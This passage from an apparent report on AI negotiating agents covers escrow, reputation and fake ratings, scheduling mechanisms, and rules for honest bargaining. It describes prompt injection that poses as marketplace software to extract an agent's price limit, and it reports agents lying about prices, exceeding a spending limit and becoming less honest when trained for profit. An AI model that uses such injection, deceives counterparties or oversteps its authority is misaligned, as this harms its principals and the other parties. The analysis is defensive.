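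The proofs also rely on descriptions of what each tool can do. If a payment provider allows charges slightly above the stated limit, spending can exceed the budget even though every proof was correct. Similarly, the Airlock can confirm that a hotel's booking service sent a confirmation, but this doesn't guarantee that the hotel will keep the room. The contract has to state whether the agency earns its fee for obtaining confirmations or for rooms that the hotels are still holding when it claims the fee. In the second case, someone has to be responsible if a hotel doesn't keep a room.

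Finally, both sides depend on the machine that runs the Airlock. An attacker who can forge an attestation could set up a false Airlock and take the passport and the money. The agent must also have no other way to reach the outside world. If it sends its requests to an outside model provider, that provider sees everything the agent sees. The Airlock also has to keep running. An agency that hosts it could switch it off, so the family would be safer with a neutral host and a bank that returns the escrow by default.

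Ciliberto and colleagues recommend listing each of these assumptions before signing. For each one, the two sides record whether they have a proof, who is responsible if it fails, how they will reduce the risk, or that they accept it. The family then knows whom to hold responsible if the hotel gives its room away, though the assumptions may still be false.

### Checking actions without checking the agent

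The agency's agent remains unverifiable throughout. The family doesn't know its code, instructions or motives, and the agency could replace the model halfway through the contract. The Airlock removes some of the actions the agent could switch to, though it doesn't detect a change of model. In the trust game, removing those actions is like deleting the column in which the AI cheats, so Alice's best response is to hand over her savings.

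The same approach would strengthen the refund in the heat-pump negotiation. The household's 3,000 would be held in a neutral Airlock instead of by the installation firm. The firm could claim the money with the crew's one-time code, but if nobody had entered the code by 15 November, the money would go back to the household. The firm could no longer avoid the refund by switching off its own computer. The two sides would still need the fallback for a withheld code, and an inspector to judge whether the pump works.

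Only the actions that the contract mentions can be checked. Every proof would still be correct even if the agency received a commission from the Aurora and a better hotel had been available for 500 euros. The contract guarantees the family a trip that meets its minimum terms, but it doesn't make the agent look for the best one. To get a cheaper trip, the family could offer the agency a fifth of whatever remains of the 2,000 euros. The agency would then have a reason to save money, and the family wouldn't need to know how the agency's agent chooses hotels.

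### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the winner its own bid | A price limit that every supplier can see | Suppliers misjudge their margins, or the buyer quotes them different limits |
| Lower the price until one supplier is left | Time for many messages, and a sensible starting price | The tender has to finish too quickly |
| Pay the second-lowest bid, with sealed commitments | Two rounds, and fines that someone else holds | The buyer hides invented bids because the fines are too small or nobody collects them |
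| Deposit | A neutral holder, and a judge who rarely convicts honest suppliers | Cheating is hard to prove or pays more than expected |
| Stages | A job that can be divided, and a check after each part | The supplier cheats in the last stage, unless a small deposit covers it |
| Escrow with an evaluator | A judge that neither side controls | Someone bribes, deceives or hacks the evaluator |
| Proof-carrying contract | Precise terms, accurate tool descriptions and a secure host | The terms leave something out, the expert is fooled, a service breaks its rules or someone forges the attestation |

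## Schedule and deal repeatedly on the strength of track records

A deposit makes cheating costly in a single deal. If the two sides expect to deal again, the loss of future business can have the same effect, even if nobody can read the company's code.

Suppose Alice and the company play the trust game every month, and she stops for good if its AI ever cheats. In thousands of dollars, the company earns 25 a month from honesty or 150 once from theft. Let δ be what a profit of 1 next month is worth to it today. Staying honest is then worth

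25 + 25δ + 25δ² + … = 25/(1 − δ),

which is at least 150 when δ is 5/6 or more. Ignoring interest, δ is the chance that there will be another deal. At 5/6 the company expects six deals on average, and six honest profits of 25 add up to 150.

Alice also has to notice the theft, which may be hard if the AI fakes a malfunction. If she recognises a fraction *d* of thefts, δ must be at least 5/(5 + *d*). If she recognises half of them, δ must be at least 10/11, so the company has to expect at least eleven deals.

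If either side knows in advance which deal will be the last, the incentive to be honest disappears in that deal, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first, as happened when Alice split the job into stages. *Reputation and Repeated Games* traces this argument to Reinhard Selten's 1978 chain-store paradox, in which a chain store faces a series of competitors.

### Free new names

Other customers can punish a cheat too, if they can see its record. But a company that can change its name for free can steal and then return under a new name with no record.

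Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a large group whose members meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Newcomers replace some members each round. Everyone can see the history of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old member with a new name.

If names are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and cooperation fails only when someone makes a mistake. This rule doesn't work if members can change names freely, because a cheater can return under a new one. The group could instead stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

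Under a more robust convention, veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this because they will be treated well later. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. An established name has to be worth enough more than a new one to deter members from cheating and starting again under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the group produces about 5% less under this convention than it would with full cooperation.

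Online traders already had similar customs. On eBay, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer at once. People who traded cards for the game *Magic* expected a trader without a reputation to send first.

In the trust game, suppose δ is 0.9, so an honest company's future is worth 250. Customers can safely trust a new name only if starting again costs the company at least 125/0.9, or about 139. The company could pay that as an entry fee, or customers could make every new name wait eight months for its first deal. Either would cost an honest newcomer more than half of the 250, but the fee, unlike the wait, benefits whoever receives it.

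A fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude a small honest firm. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose *once-in-a-lifetime identifiers*. An intermediary gives each person one certificate per marketplace, and customers refuse to trust anyone without one. To protect privacy, the intermediary signs the name a person will use there without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper so that the signature copies onto the page inside. The intermediary knows who has a certificate but not which name they use.

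For AI agents, the certificate should go to the principal, because one principal can start thousands of agents. The issuer would also have to find out who owns each company, or a cheat could register a new company.

### A long-lived company and one-time customers

A household may buy one heat pump in fifteen years, while the installer sells hundreds. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine analysed this kind of imbalance in 1989. In their model, a long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once and can see its past actions. The opponents think there is at least a small chance that the long-lived player is committed to one particular action. Fudenberg and Levine proved that a patient enough player can earn nearly as much as if it could publicly bind itself to that action.

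This is because its opponents can be surprised only a limited number of times. Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that the company is always honest, and a customer walks away only if she puts the chance of honest conduct below 80%. If customers then see the company act honestly, their belief that it is always honest rises by a factor of more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. Twenty of these increases raise the belief from 1% to above 80%, so at most 20 customers will walk away, which is a small loss for a company that expects thousands.

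This assumes that customers see how the company behaves even when they don't hire it. In the trust game, a customer who walks away learns nothing. If customers think that more than one in five new companies would steal whatever the consequences, the first customer walks away, the next has no more evidence than she did, and the company never builds a record. The company could start with sums small enough for customers to risk, or put down a deposit until it has a record.

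The household has no such future dealings to protect, but the firm that supplies its agent might, if it serves many households and its own record suffers when they don't pay.

### What the record belongs to

An agent that has completed 200 deals without problems may have a new model, new instructions or a new owner since the last one. Its record may still matter, depending on what the record covers.

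| Whose record it is | What it helps to predict | What can make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | Whether it will give up a quick gain to protect later business | A sale of the business, or financial trouble |
| The deployment: program, instructions and tools | How this agent makes claims and offers | Any update |
| The model version | Habits that many agents share, such as conceding quickly | A new version, or instructions that override the habit |

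The principal's record matters most when judging whether a promise will be kept, because the principal loses future business if its agent breaks the promise. A customer judging the agent's habits also needs to know how many deals it has made since it was last changed, so each entry in the record should include a hash of the deployment. If deals are independent and alike, 200 clean deals imply with 95% confidence that the agent cheats in at most 1.5% of deals. If only three of those deals came after the latest update, the upper limit for the current deployment is 63%.

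Owners can also sell a good name. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis in which owners who are about to leave have a reason to stay honest because they can sell their names privately. But the next customer may be trusting a new owner who did nothing to earn the record. Customers should be able to see when a name has been sold.

The owner of a track record also mustn't be able to delete bad entries. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a large population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and finds that if players can erase their records, cooperation can't be sustained in any equilibrium where each player would strictly lose by deviating.

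### Fake reviewers and staged trades

The largest public experiment with agent reputation so far is ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that went live in January 2026. It gives each agent an identity that its owner can transfer, and lets other accounts rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May.

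| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same original source of funds. This is evidence of a common owner but not proof, since unrelated people might get their first tokens from the same place. They also found, independently of that test, that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never sent the type of payment that agents there normally use.

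The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do it from a new account. On Base, the median cost of a rating was $0.0027, and one top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. The ratings have no common scale, and the registry summarizes them with a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

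Nobody has shown that customers lost money by relying on these scores. The standard's designers also warn against using the unfiltered average and expect others to build better scores from the raw data, but filtering can't recover evidence that reviewers never supplied.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real transaction, using medians, and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each account. ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard, could supply some of these transactions, because Mao and colleagues report that its jobs can feed into an agent's ERC-8004 record.

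Proof of payment won't stop staged trades, in which an owner buys from itself through a second account. The money comes back, so the fake record costs only the fees. With a 5% marketplace fee, the company in the trust game would have to stage $2.5 million in sales before the fees reached the $125,000 it gains by cheating Alice. With no fee, the record would cost almost nothing. A customer should give more weight to money the seller couldn't have got back.

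*AgentValve* (2026) uses a network of trust to limit what fake identities can gain. Suppose two honest firms are willing to risk 500 and 300 on an agent. Its owner can create a thousand more agents that vouch for one another, but this doesn't increase the total of 800 that the honest firms are willing to risk.

MolTrust, a Swiss company, has run a registry of agents since March 2026. According to the company's own account, *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), both sides sign a record of each interaction and the registry calculates a score for each agent. A principal can forbid its agent to deal with anyone below a chosen score, such as 60. Requiring two signatures prevents one side from inventing a deal, but an owner with two agents can supply both, and a cheat may refuse to sign. The system also still depends on one organisation to run the registry.

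Even an accurate track record can mislead if the deals were small. Kroehl cites a marketplace where bots made 165 million transactions worth $50 million in total, or about 30 cents each. An agent might keep its word in thousands of deals that size because cheating wasn't worth the trouble, and still steal a deposit of 3,000.

Agents should also look up a seller's record themselves instead of accepting the seller's description of its reputation. According to InfoQ (2025), appeals to authority and popularity led two small models to pay more to malicious sellers in Microsoft's simulated Magentic Marketplace. Larger models may resist such appeals better, but looking up the record in a database avoids the problem.

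### A scheduling dispute without prices

Two people, A and B, need to meet once this week. A's attested calendar shows that A is free on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. B is also free on all three days, but A can't check B's calendar.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Value to B | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 9 |

Tuesday has the highest total. If B's agent says only Wednesday is free, A can accept or go without the meeting. A accepts, so B gains 2 and A loses 6 compared with Tuesday.

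This lie is safe because B can see A's calendar. If B couldn't see it and had to submit a single list, naming only Wednesday might leave B without a meeting. Suppose A is free on Wednesday with probability *w* and on Tuesday with probability *t*, independently. Naming only Wednesday earns B 8*w* on average. Naming both days earns 6*t* + 8*w*(1 − *t*) if A takes Tuesday when it can, which is better for B whenever *w* is below 3/4. A's agent should therefore ask for B's list first and only then prove which of those slots are free.

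An open calendar can also reveal when someone is travelling or how badly a supplier needs work. And attestation wouldn't stop A from blocking out Wednesday with an invented appointment.

A can require B to offer two slots, and A then chooses one. B's best pair is Tuesday and Wednesday, and A takes Tuesday. A must be free at both times. Otherwise, B could see from A's calendar that Thursday is full and offer Wednesday and Thursday, leaving A only Wednesday.

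This rule hurts a B who really has only one free slot. An exception for such cases would let B tell the original lie again unless B had to show evidence, such as a confirmation of the conflicting booking. The rule can also choose the wrong day. If Wednesday were worth 14 to B, it would have the highest total, but A would still take Tuesday.

A and B could take turns choosing the day each week. If their values were the same every week, they would alternate between Monday and Wednesday, for an average total of 10.5. That is better than the 9 they get when B always lies, but worse than Tuesday's 13.

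B could still claim to be busy whenever A chose Monday, so B should lose its next turn each time it refuses. If B refused Monday and A chose Tuesday instead, B would gain 4. But B would then lose 6 by missing its next turn, because A would pick Monday again. If B cares about next week nearly as much as this one, it should accept Monday.

Sometimes B really does need Wednesday. Suppose that in half of all weeks, at random, Wednesday is worth 16 to B instead of 8, which makes it the best day overall. B would like to claim that every week is urgent. But if B has a budget of exactly ten such claims over 20 weeks and must use them all, it does best to save them for the urgent weeks, because a claim gains it 10 in an urgent week and only 2 in an ordinary one.

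| Average per week | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Tuesday | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| B claims every week is urgent | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| B has a budget, and half the weeks are urgent | 4 | 11 | 15 |

A meets on ten Tuesdays and ten Wednesdays whichever weeks B chooses, so A gets an average of 4. A can do this by counting B's claims, without checking whether they are true.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proves a general version of this result. Each side reports its preferences on many similar decisions, and its reports must match the known frequency of each preference. As the number of decisions grows, the share of wrong decisions falls to zero. A side that reports as truthfully as the required frequencies allow gets close to its intended payoff, whatever the others do. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and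 Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the paper, but the theorem still holds.

Over a short period, chance will make some reports wrong. B will rarely have exactly ten urgent weeks in 20, so on average it has to misreport about 9% of the 20 weeks. Over 100 weeks, this falls to 4%.

The method needs no payments, and Jackson and Sonnenschein show that it can also overcome the limits on price bargaining that Myerson and Satterthwaite found. For example, a workshop and a factory that trade hundreds of parts could each get a budget that fixes the proportions of high, middle and low figures they report. But the decisions must be independent, and the two sides must know how often each preference really occurs. If B has urgent weeks more often than its budget assumes, it can't report them all as urgent. If B can return under a new name, it gets a new budget.

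*A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System* (Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1994) presents three scheduling methods that users can't manipulate, but only for closed systems. The simplest doesn't keep calendars private. The other two do, but they require more computation.

### How AI agents handle calendars

Even agents with no reason to lie have trouble deciding what to reveal. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave each of five agents a private calendar with 16 slots and had them arrange five meetings, each with three participants. Each agent could move its existing errands, at a cost known only to itself. The table shows the results when some errands were costlier to move than others. Excess cost is the disruption beyond what an ideal scheduler would have caused, counting only meetings that took place. The leakage score measures how much the other agents learned about an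 agent's calendar.

| Model | Meetings arranged | Excess cost | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 15.3 |

GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little, but it had the highest costs and the most uneven division of the burden. Zou and colleagues warn that silence can deprive other agents of the cost information they need to share the burden fairly. Silence doesn't always have this effect, since Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and had the lowest excess cost. Both models arranged fewer meetings than those that revealed the most. The leakage scores are probably too low, because they rely on agents' own accounts of what they learned, and an outside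 judge found more leakage.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* is closer to the dispute between A and B, because the other party has its own goals and private information and may be hostile. It scores both the value an agent secures for its user and the care it takes in the process. Frontier models usually arranged the meeting but often accepted a poor time. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helped but didn't solve the problem. A test that counted only completed bookings would treat A's Wednesday meeting as a success.

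### TASMAN: knowing whom to trust and acting on it

A track record is useful only if the agent acts on it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TASMAN, a series of negotiations in which one party secretly wants no agreement.

In each game, five agents negotiated over five issues in a project, such as its budget and location. They took turns proposing complete deals, and a deal passed if four of the five accepted it. Every game had at least one deal that the four honest agents could all accept, so they could succeed without the saboteur. The same agents played 20 games in a row. Between games, each agent kept a private trust score for each of the others, but no transcripts.

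The agents set these scores in three ways. In the *beta reputation system*, the agent counted good and bad behaviour, and a formula converted the counts into a score. In the formula's simplest form, eight good observations and two bad ones give (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. In the second method the agent followed a fixed rubric, and in the third it chose its own criteria.

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning enabled. By the fifth game, honest agents trusted the saboteur least in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. The best method depended on the model, but the beta system averaged above 89% for both.

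But the scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of deals. To find out how much value the agents were missing, Sarker and colleagues replayed the games with the same scores and added instructions on how to use the scores. These are the results for Grok in groups with one hard bargainer, an agent that holds out for more than its minimum.

| How agents set the scores | Agreement with scores alone | Same scores with instructions | Share of failures avoided |
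|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 35.5% | 66.0% | 47% |
| Fixed rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 44% |
| Agent's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 30% |

The instructions alone didn't work. Grok's agreement rate was 49% when every score was fixed at 0.5 and 55.5% when the scores were random. In groups with two hard bargainers, the same scores and instructions raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but benefited less, because it often ignored its scores when voting.

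In many of the failed negotiations, an honest agent proposed a deal that every honest party could accept, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. That bargainer had usually identified whom to distrust, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's predictable rejection made its own vote decisive. Before each vote, a principal could use ordinary code to count the expected votes and warn the agent if its own would be decisive.

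More capable models may have less need for trust scores. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed in about 95% of games without them, though 14.7% of GPT-5.4 Mini's agreements gave some party less than its minimum. The saboteur's record was also easy to read, because it kept the same name and tried to block agreement in every game. A more patient cheat would cooperate for nineteen games and then cheat in a twentieth that was worth more.

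## Set rules for honest and safe conduct, and test them

Deposits, proofs and track records cover only part of a negotiation, and much of the rest is ordinary talk. If the installation firm's agent writes that it can't go below 9,000, the firm loses no deposit if that is false. The firm has to decide beforehand whether its agent may make such a claim, and the household has to decide how its own agent may reply.

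### What an agent owes each side

An agent owes its principal loyalty. It should pursue the principal's interests, keep the principal's secrets, stay within the limits the principal sets and report what it agreed to. It owes the other side much less. The household's agent doesn't have to get the firm a good price or mention that the old boiler has just failed. But it shouldn't deceive the firm, hijack the firm's agent or make promises that the household won't keep.

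AI developers are still working out how to reconcile these duties. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from October 2026 that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The company has explored having users sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how often an agent should check back with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and Anthropic declined to comment, so these are ideas rather than a policy.

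### Lying, misleading, silence and bluffing

In the heat-pump negotiation, the firm would accept 8,300. Its equipment costs 6,100, which is the 7,500 invoice minus a 1,400 rebate. The firm's agent could handle the household's questions in four ways.

| Conduct | What the firm's agent writes |
|---|---|
| Lying | "The equipment costs us 7,500." |
| Misleading | "The wholesaler invoiced us 7,500." |
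| Staying silent | "We don't discuss our costs." |
| Bluffing about the reservation price | "We can't go below 9,000." |

The misleading sentence is true, but the agent chose it to make the household believe something false. The bluff is false, but people disagree about whether it counts as a lie. "Our price is 9,000" is neither misleading nor a bluff, because it makes an offer and leaves open what else the firm might accept.

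American legal ethics treats these cases differently. Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. The comment to the rule adds that a half-truth can count as a false statement, but that lawyers generally don't have to volunteer facts to the other side. It also excludes estimates of value and statements about what settlement a party would accept, because negotiators don't ordinarily take them as statements of fact. Making such statements is often called *puffing*.

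The association narrowed the exception in a formal opinion in 2006. A lawyer may say that a client doesn't wish to pay more than $50 even if the client's board has authorised more, but may not say that the board has formally rejected any higher figure. The rules bind lawyers, not software, but the distinction is useful for AI agents because their limits are often written down. If an agent falsely says "My program blocks any price below 9,000", that resembles the false statement about the board, because it is a factual claim that somebody could check by opening a file.

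### The dispute over bluffing

In 1968 the business writer Albert Carr defended bluffing in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, an article in the Harvard Business Review. He compared business to poker, where nobody thinks worse of players for bluffing, although marking the cards is still cheating. He argued that a bluff isn't an ordinary lie because everyone knows that the truth isn't expected.

In 1995, the philosopher Alan Strudler defended a narrower practice, making false statements about reservation prices. He argued that these statements can help two strangers who don't trust each other work towards a deal. If both exaggerate and expect the other to do the same, neither has to reveal their real limit first.

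Critics reply that a bluff works only when somebody believes it. If the household gave the 9,000 no weight, the firm would gain nothing by writing it. A custom can also be widespread without everyone having agreed to it, and a household that buys one heat pump in fifteen years may not know the custom. The philosopher Thomas Carson took a middle view in 1993, holding that it is usually wrong for negotiators to misstate their negotiating position, but permissible when they have good reason to think the other side is doing the same.

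Bluffing can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a firm would accept as little as 8,300 from each of 100 households, of which 80 would pay up to 9,800 and 20 would pay up to 8,700. Without a bluff, the 80 pay 8,800 each and the 20 pay 8,500, so the firm gains 44,000 over its minimum price. If its agent says 9,000 is the lowest possible price and everyone believes it, the 80 pay 9,000 and the other 20 leave. The firm then gains 56,000, which is 12,000 more, but the households lose 20,000, so the two sides together are 8,000 worse off.

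### When only one side's statements can be checked

Verification weakens Carr's defence of bluffing for the verified side. Poker players all know that the others are hiding their cards. But if the firm presents its agent as verified because of the refund rule, the household may reasonably trust the agent's 9,000 price claim more than the same claim from an unknown agent. The household then no longer understands that the truth isn't expected. Carr's argument would cover the bluff only if the firm made clear that nobody had checked the price claim.

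Carson's argument supports the opposite conclusion. The firm can't check the household's rival quote of 8,400 and has some reason to suspect it's invented, so it has a plausible claim to self-defence. The household's claim is weaker. If the firm proves its lowest price is 8,300, the household can't excuse an invented quote by saying the firm was probably bluffing too. It can use that excuse only for matters the firm hasn't proved, such as the cost of the equipment.

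One argument is harder on the firm and the other on the household, and neither settles whether bluffing is acceptable. The two sides do differ in practice, because a bluff about a limit imitates a commitment, and the verifiable side can make a real one. If the firm puts a minimum of 9,000 in its readable program, "we can't go below 9,000" becomes true. The firm still turns away the 20 households, so its honesty doesn't make the outcome more efficient. Unlike a bluffer, it also can't quietly back down.

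The side that can't be verified can't credibly commit to its bluff. If many households invent rival quotes, the firm will ignore all rival quotes, including real ones. An invented quote may therefore mainly harm other households.

### What developers require

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 sets a strict standard of honesty towards everyone a model deals with, including people it doesn't represent. Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, even with technically true statements meant to create a false impression, though it may decline to reveal information. The constitution also lists not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf among the marks of a good professional. It doesn't count arguing a side or playing a role that the user has set up as lying, but it seems a stretch to treat haggling as that kind of performance when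 the household is meant to believe the 9,000.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, states the rule against lying mainly in terms of the user and gives less direct guidance about the other party to a deal. The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are more alike in their rules about instructions. Under both, a model should treat instructions in documents and tool outputs as information, with no authority of their own. The constitution explicitly extends this to instructions from other AI agents that aren't the model's principals.

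Both companies revise these documents, so a principal should read the version that applies to its model. The principal should also test how the model behaves. The agent that falsely gave $2.30 as its lowest price for a loaf of bread ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after publishing the constitution.

### Whether honesty leaves an agent open to exploitation

An honest agent may negotiate with one that is willing to lie. Agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit became less honest and won better prices from untrained opponents, so dishonesty can be profitable. But an honest agent can still keep its reservation price secret, refuse bad offers and walk away. How much it loses by not lying depends on how much the other side would have believed its lies.

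Experiments suggest that agents gain little from being generally ruthless. In Anthropic's Project Swap, according to Colliander, half the agents were told to be ruthless and the other half were told to see that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to the stronger Opus raised scores by six times as much. Anthropic also found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions in Project Deal.

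Friendliness helped in a much larger tournament. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other. They haggled over a chair, then negotiated a tenancy and a job offer, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy.

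Warm agents reached more deals in both kinds of negotiation and left their opponents more satisfied. In the tenancy and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall. They earned less per deal, however, while dominant agents claimed more. Reaching more deals can make up for earning less from each one. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and earns 45 points per deal, while a cold agent reaches a deal in 70% and earns 55. The warm agent averages 40.5 points per negotiation and the cold one 38.5.

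Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. A household with no heating in January is one example.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of honesty, because a warm agent can still lie and a ruthless one can bargain hard without saying anything false. The experiments show that a principal can forbid cruelty without getting much worse results, but they don't show that honesty is always an advantage.

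Known honesty can also make it harder for an agent to keep its limit private. Suppose the household knows that the firm's agent never lies, and asks whether the firm could accept less than 9,000. If the agent says "no" whenever that is true and declines to answer otherwise, declining reveals that the firm could accept less. The same unravelling happens with receipts, but here the agent's reputation serves as the proof. To keep its limit private, the agent has to decline every such question, even when a truthful "no" would help. That protects firms with low limits but disadvantages firms whose limit really is 9,000, though those firms can still offer proof.

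An honest agent on the unverifiable side forgoes the gains from lying but still gets no credit for telling the truth, because nobody knows it is honest. It needs assurances that don't depend on the other side's trust, such as escrow or a signed quote.

### Messages that try to take over an agent

Prompt injection goes beyond bluffing by exploiting the fact that a language model receives its principal's instructions and the other side's messages in the same stream of text. The other side might pose as the marketplace's software and ask the agent to restate its lowest price "for validation". A person would probably see through this, but a model trained to follow instructions may comply.

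According to Walsh, an agent that used prompt injection was among the tournament's most successful at claiming value, but the overall winner instead reasoned step by step about its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities before making offers. Prompt injection is hard to defend even on Carr's view, because it is closer to reading an opponent's cards than to bluffing about one's own.

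A small chance of leaking a secret becomes a large one when an attacker can keep trying. If an agent reveals its limit in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Telling the model to keep the limit secret may lower the 1%, but giving the model only a target price and keeping the limit in separate code is more reliable.

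That code can also leak the firm's limit. Suppose the limit is between 8,000 and 10,000, and the firm's agent always answers "would you accept this price?" correctly. The household's agent can halve the range with each question and find the limit to within 10 in eight questions. The firm's agent should therefore respond only to binding offers, and its code should be able to block a deal but should not automatically accept every price above the limit.

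### Rules for the verifiable side

The verifiable side should state what its attestation covers, next to the attestation itself. The firm's agent could write, "You can check our refund rule. Nobody has checked our prices, costs or delivery dates." Without the second sentence, the household may trust a claim about costs because of evidence about refunds. This disclosure will make some customers trust the firm less, and a competitor that displays only a badge may win their business.

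The firm's agent should also say when the evidence expires. If the firm changes its program or its instructions during the negotiation, its agent should announce the change and invite a new check. Otherwise, the household might rely on an inspection of a version that is no longer in use. An announcement gives the household a chance to reopen settled terms, so the firm will want to postpone routine updates until the deal is signed.

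### Rules for the unverifiable side

Before the other side relies on a claim or promise it can't check, the unverifiable side should point this out and offer a substitute. The household's agent could write, "You can't check that we'll pay the 6,000, but we can put it in escrow before you start." If the household could earn 10% a year on that money, two months in escrow would cost it 100. The offer also draws attention to a weakness, which the firm may use to ask for more.

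Sometimes no substitute exists, for example when the rival installer has forbidden the household to show its quote to anyone. The household's agent can then mention the quote, say that it can't provide proof, and accept that the firm may ignore the quote. The agent shouldn't forward an edited document or describe the quote as verified. The household may lose a discount it deserved as a result.

### Rules for both sides

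Neither agent should make false statements, including about its own limits. Each can make offers, argue for them and decline to answer. In the example of the 100 households, this rule costs the firm 12,000. In return, an agent's principal won't have to defend a false statement in a permanent transcript, and other agents can take the agent's plain statements seriously. A principal that still wants its agent to bluff should at least allow bluffing only about what the principal would accept, and forbid the agent to invent facts such as costs, rival offers and board decisions.

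Each agent should treat the other side's messages as claims, never as instructions, though it can still consider any proposal on its merits. If the firm's agent writes that the household must now pay into a different bank account, the household's agent knows only that it received this message, so it should confirm the account through a channel it already trusts. Such checks slow down some legitimate requests, and an agent that is too suspicious may treat an ordinary change of delivery date as an attack.

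An agent also has to stay within its authority. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. A hard limit in code would have blocked the payment. It would also block a $510 purchase that the buyer would gladly have accepted, so the code should let the agent ask its principal to raise the limit.

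The other side needs to know that the agent is authorised to agree to a particular deal, but it doesn't need to see the whole mandate. If the household showed the firm a signed document authorising its agent to pay up to 9,800, the firm would ask for 9,800. The household could instead wait until the two agents have settled on terms, then confirm that its agent is authorised to accept those exact terms.

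Above a set stake, the agent should ask its principal before committing. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of deals, the principal would catch 80% of those mistakes, and each question costs the principal 16 in time and delay. If a mistake would lose an amount *S*, asking is worthwhile when

0.02 × 0.8 × *S* > 16,

so when *S* is more than 1,000. The threshold should apply to the running total as well, because thirty deals of 900 each would otherwise commit 27,000 without a single question.

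Mao and colleagues distinguish levels of autonomy that can help with this choice. A supervised agent carries out types of transaction a person has approved in advance, and people decide the exceptions. A delegated agent handles a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review them periodically. A household buying a heat pump probably wants a supervised agent, while a factory that reorders screws every week can use a delegated one. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should be deployed to trade unsupervised, as they did in Project Deal.

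Asking the principal takes time, and an offer may expire while the agent waits. The other side can exploit this with a false deadline, so the principal should decide in advance what the agent does if it gets no answer. Declining the offer is usually the safer default.

### A test plan

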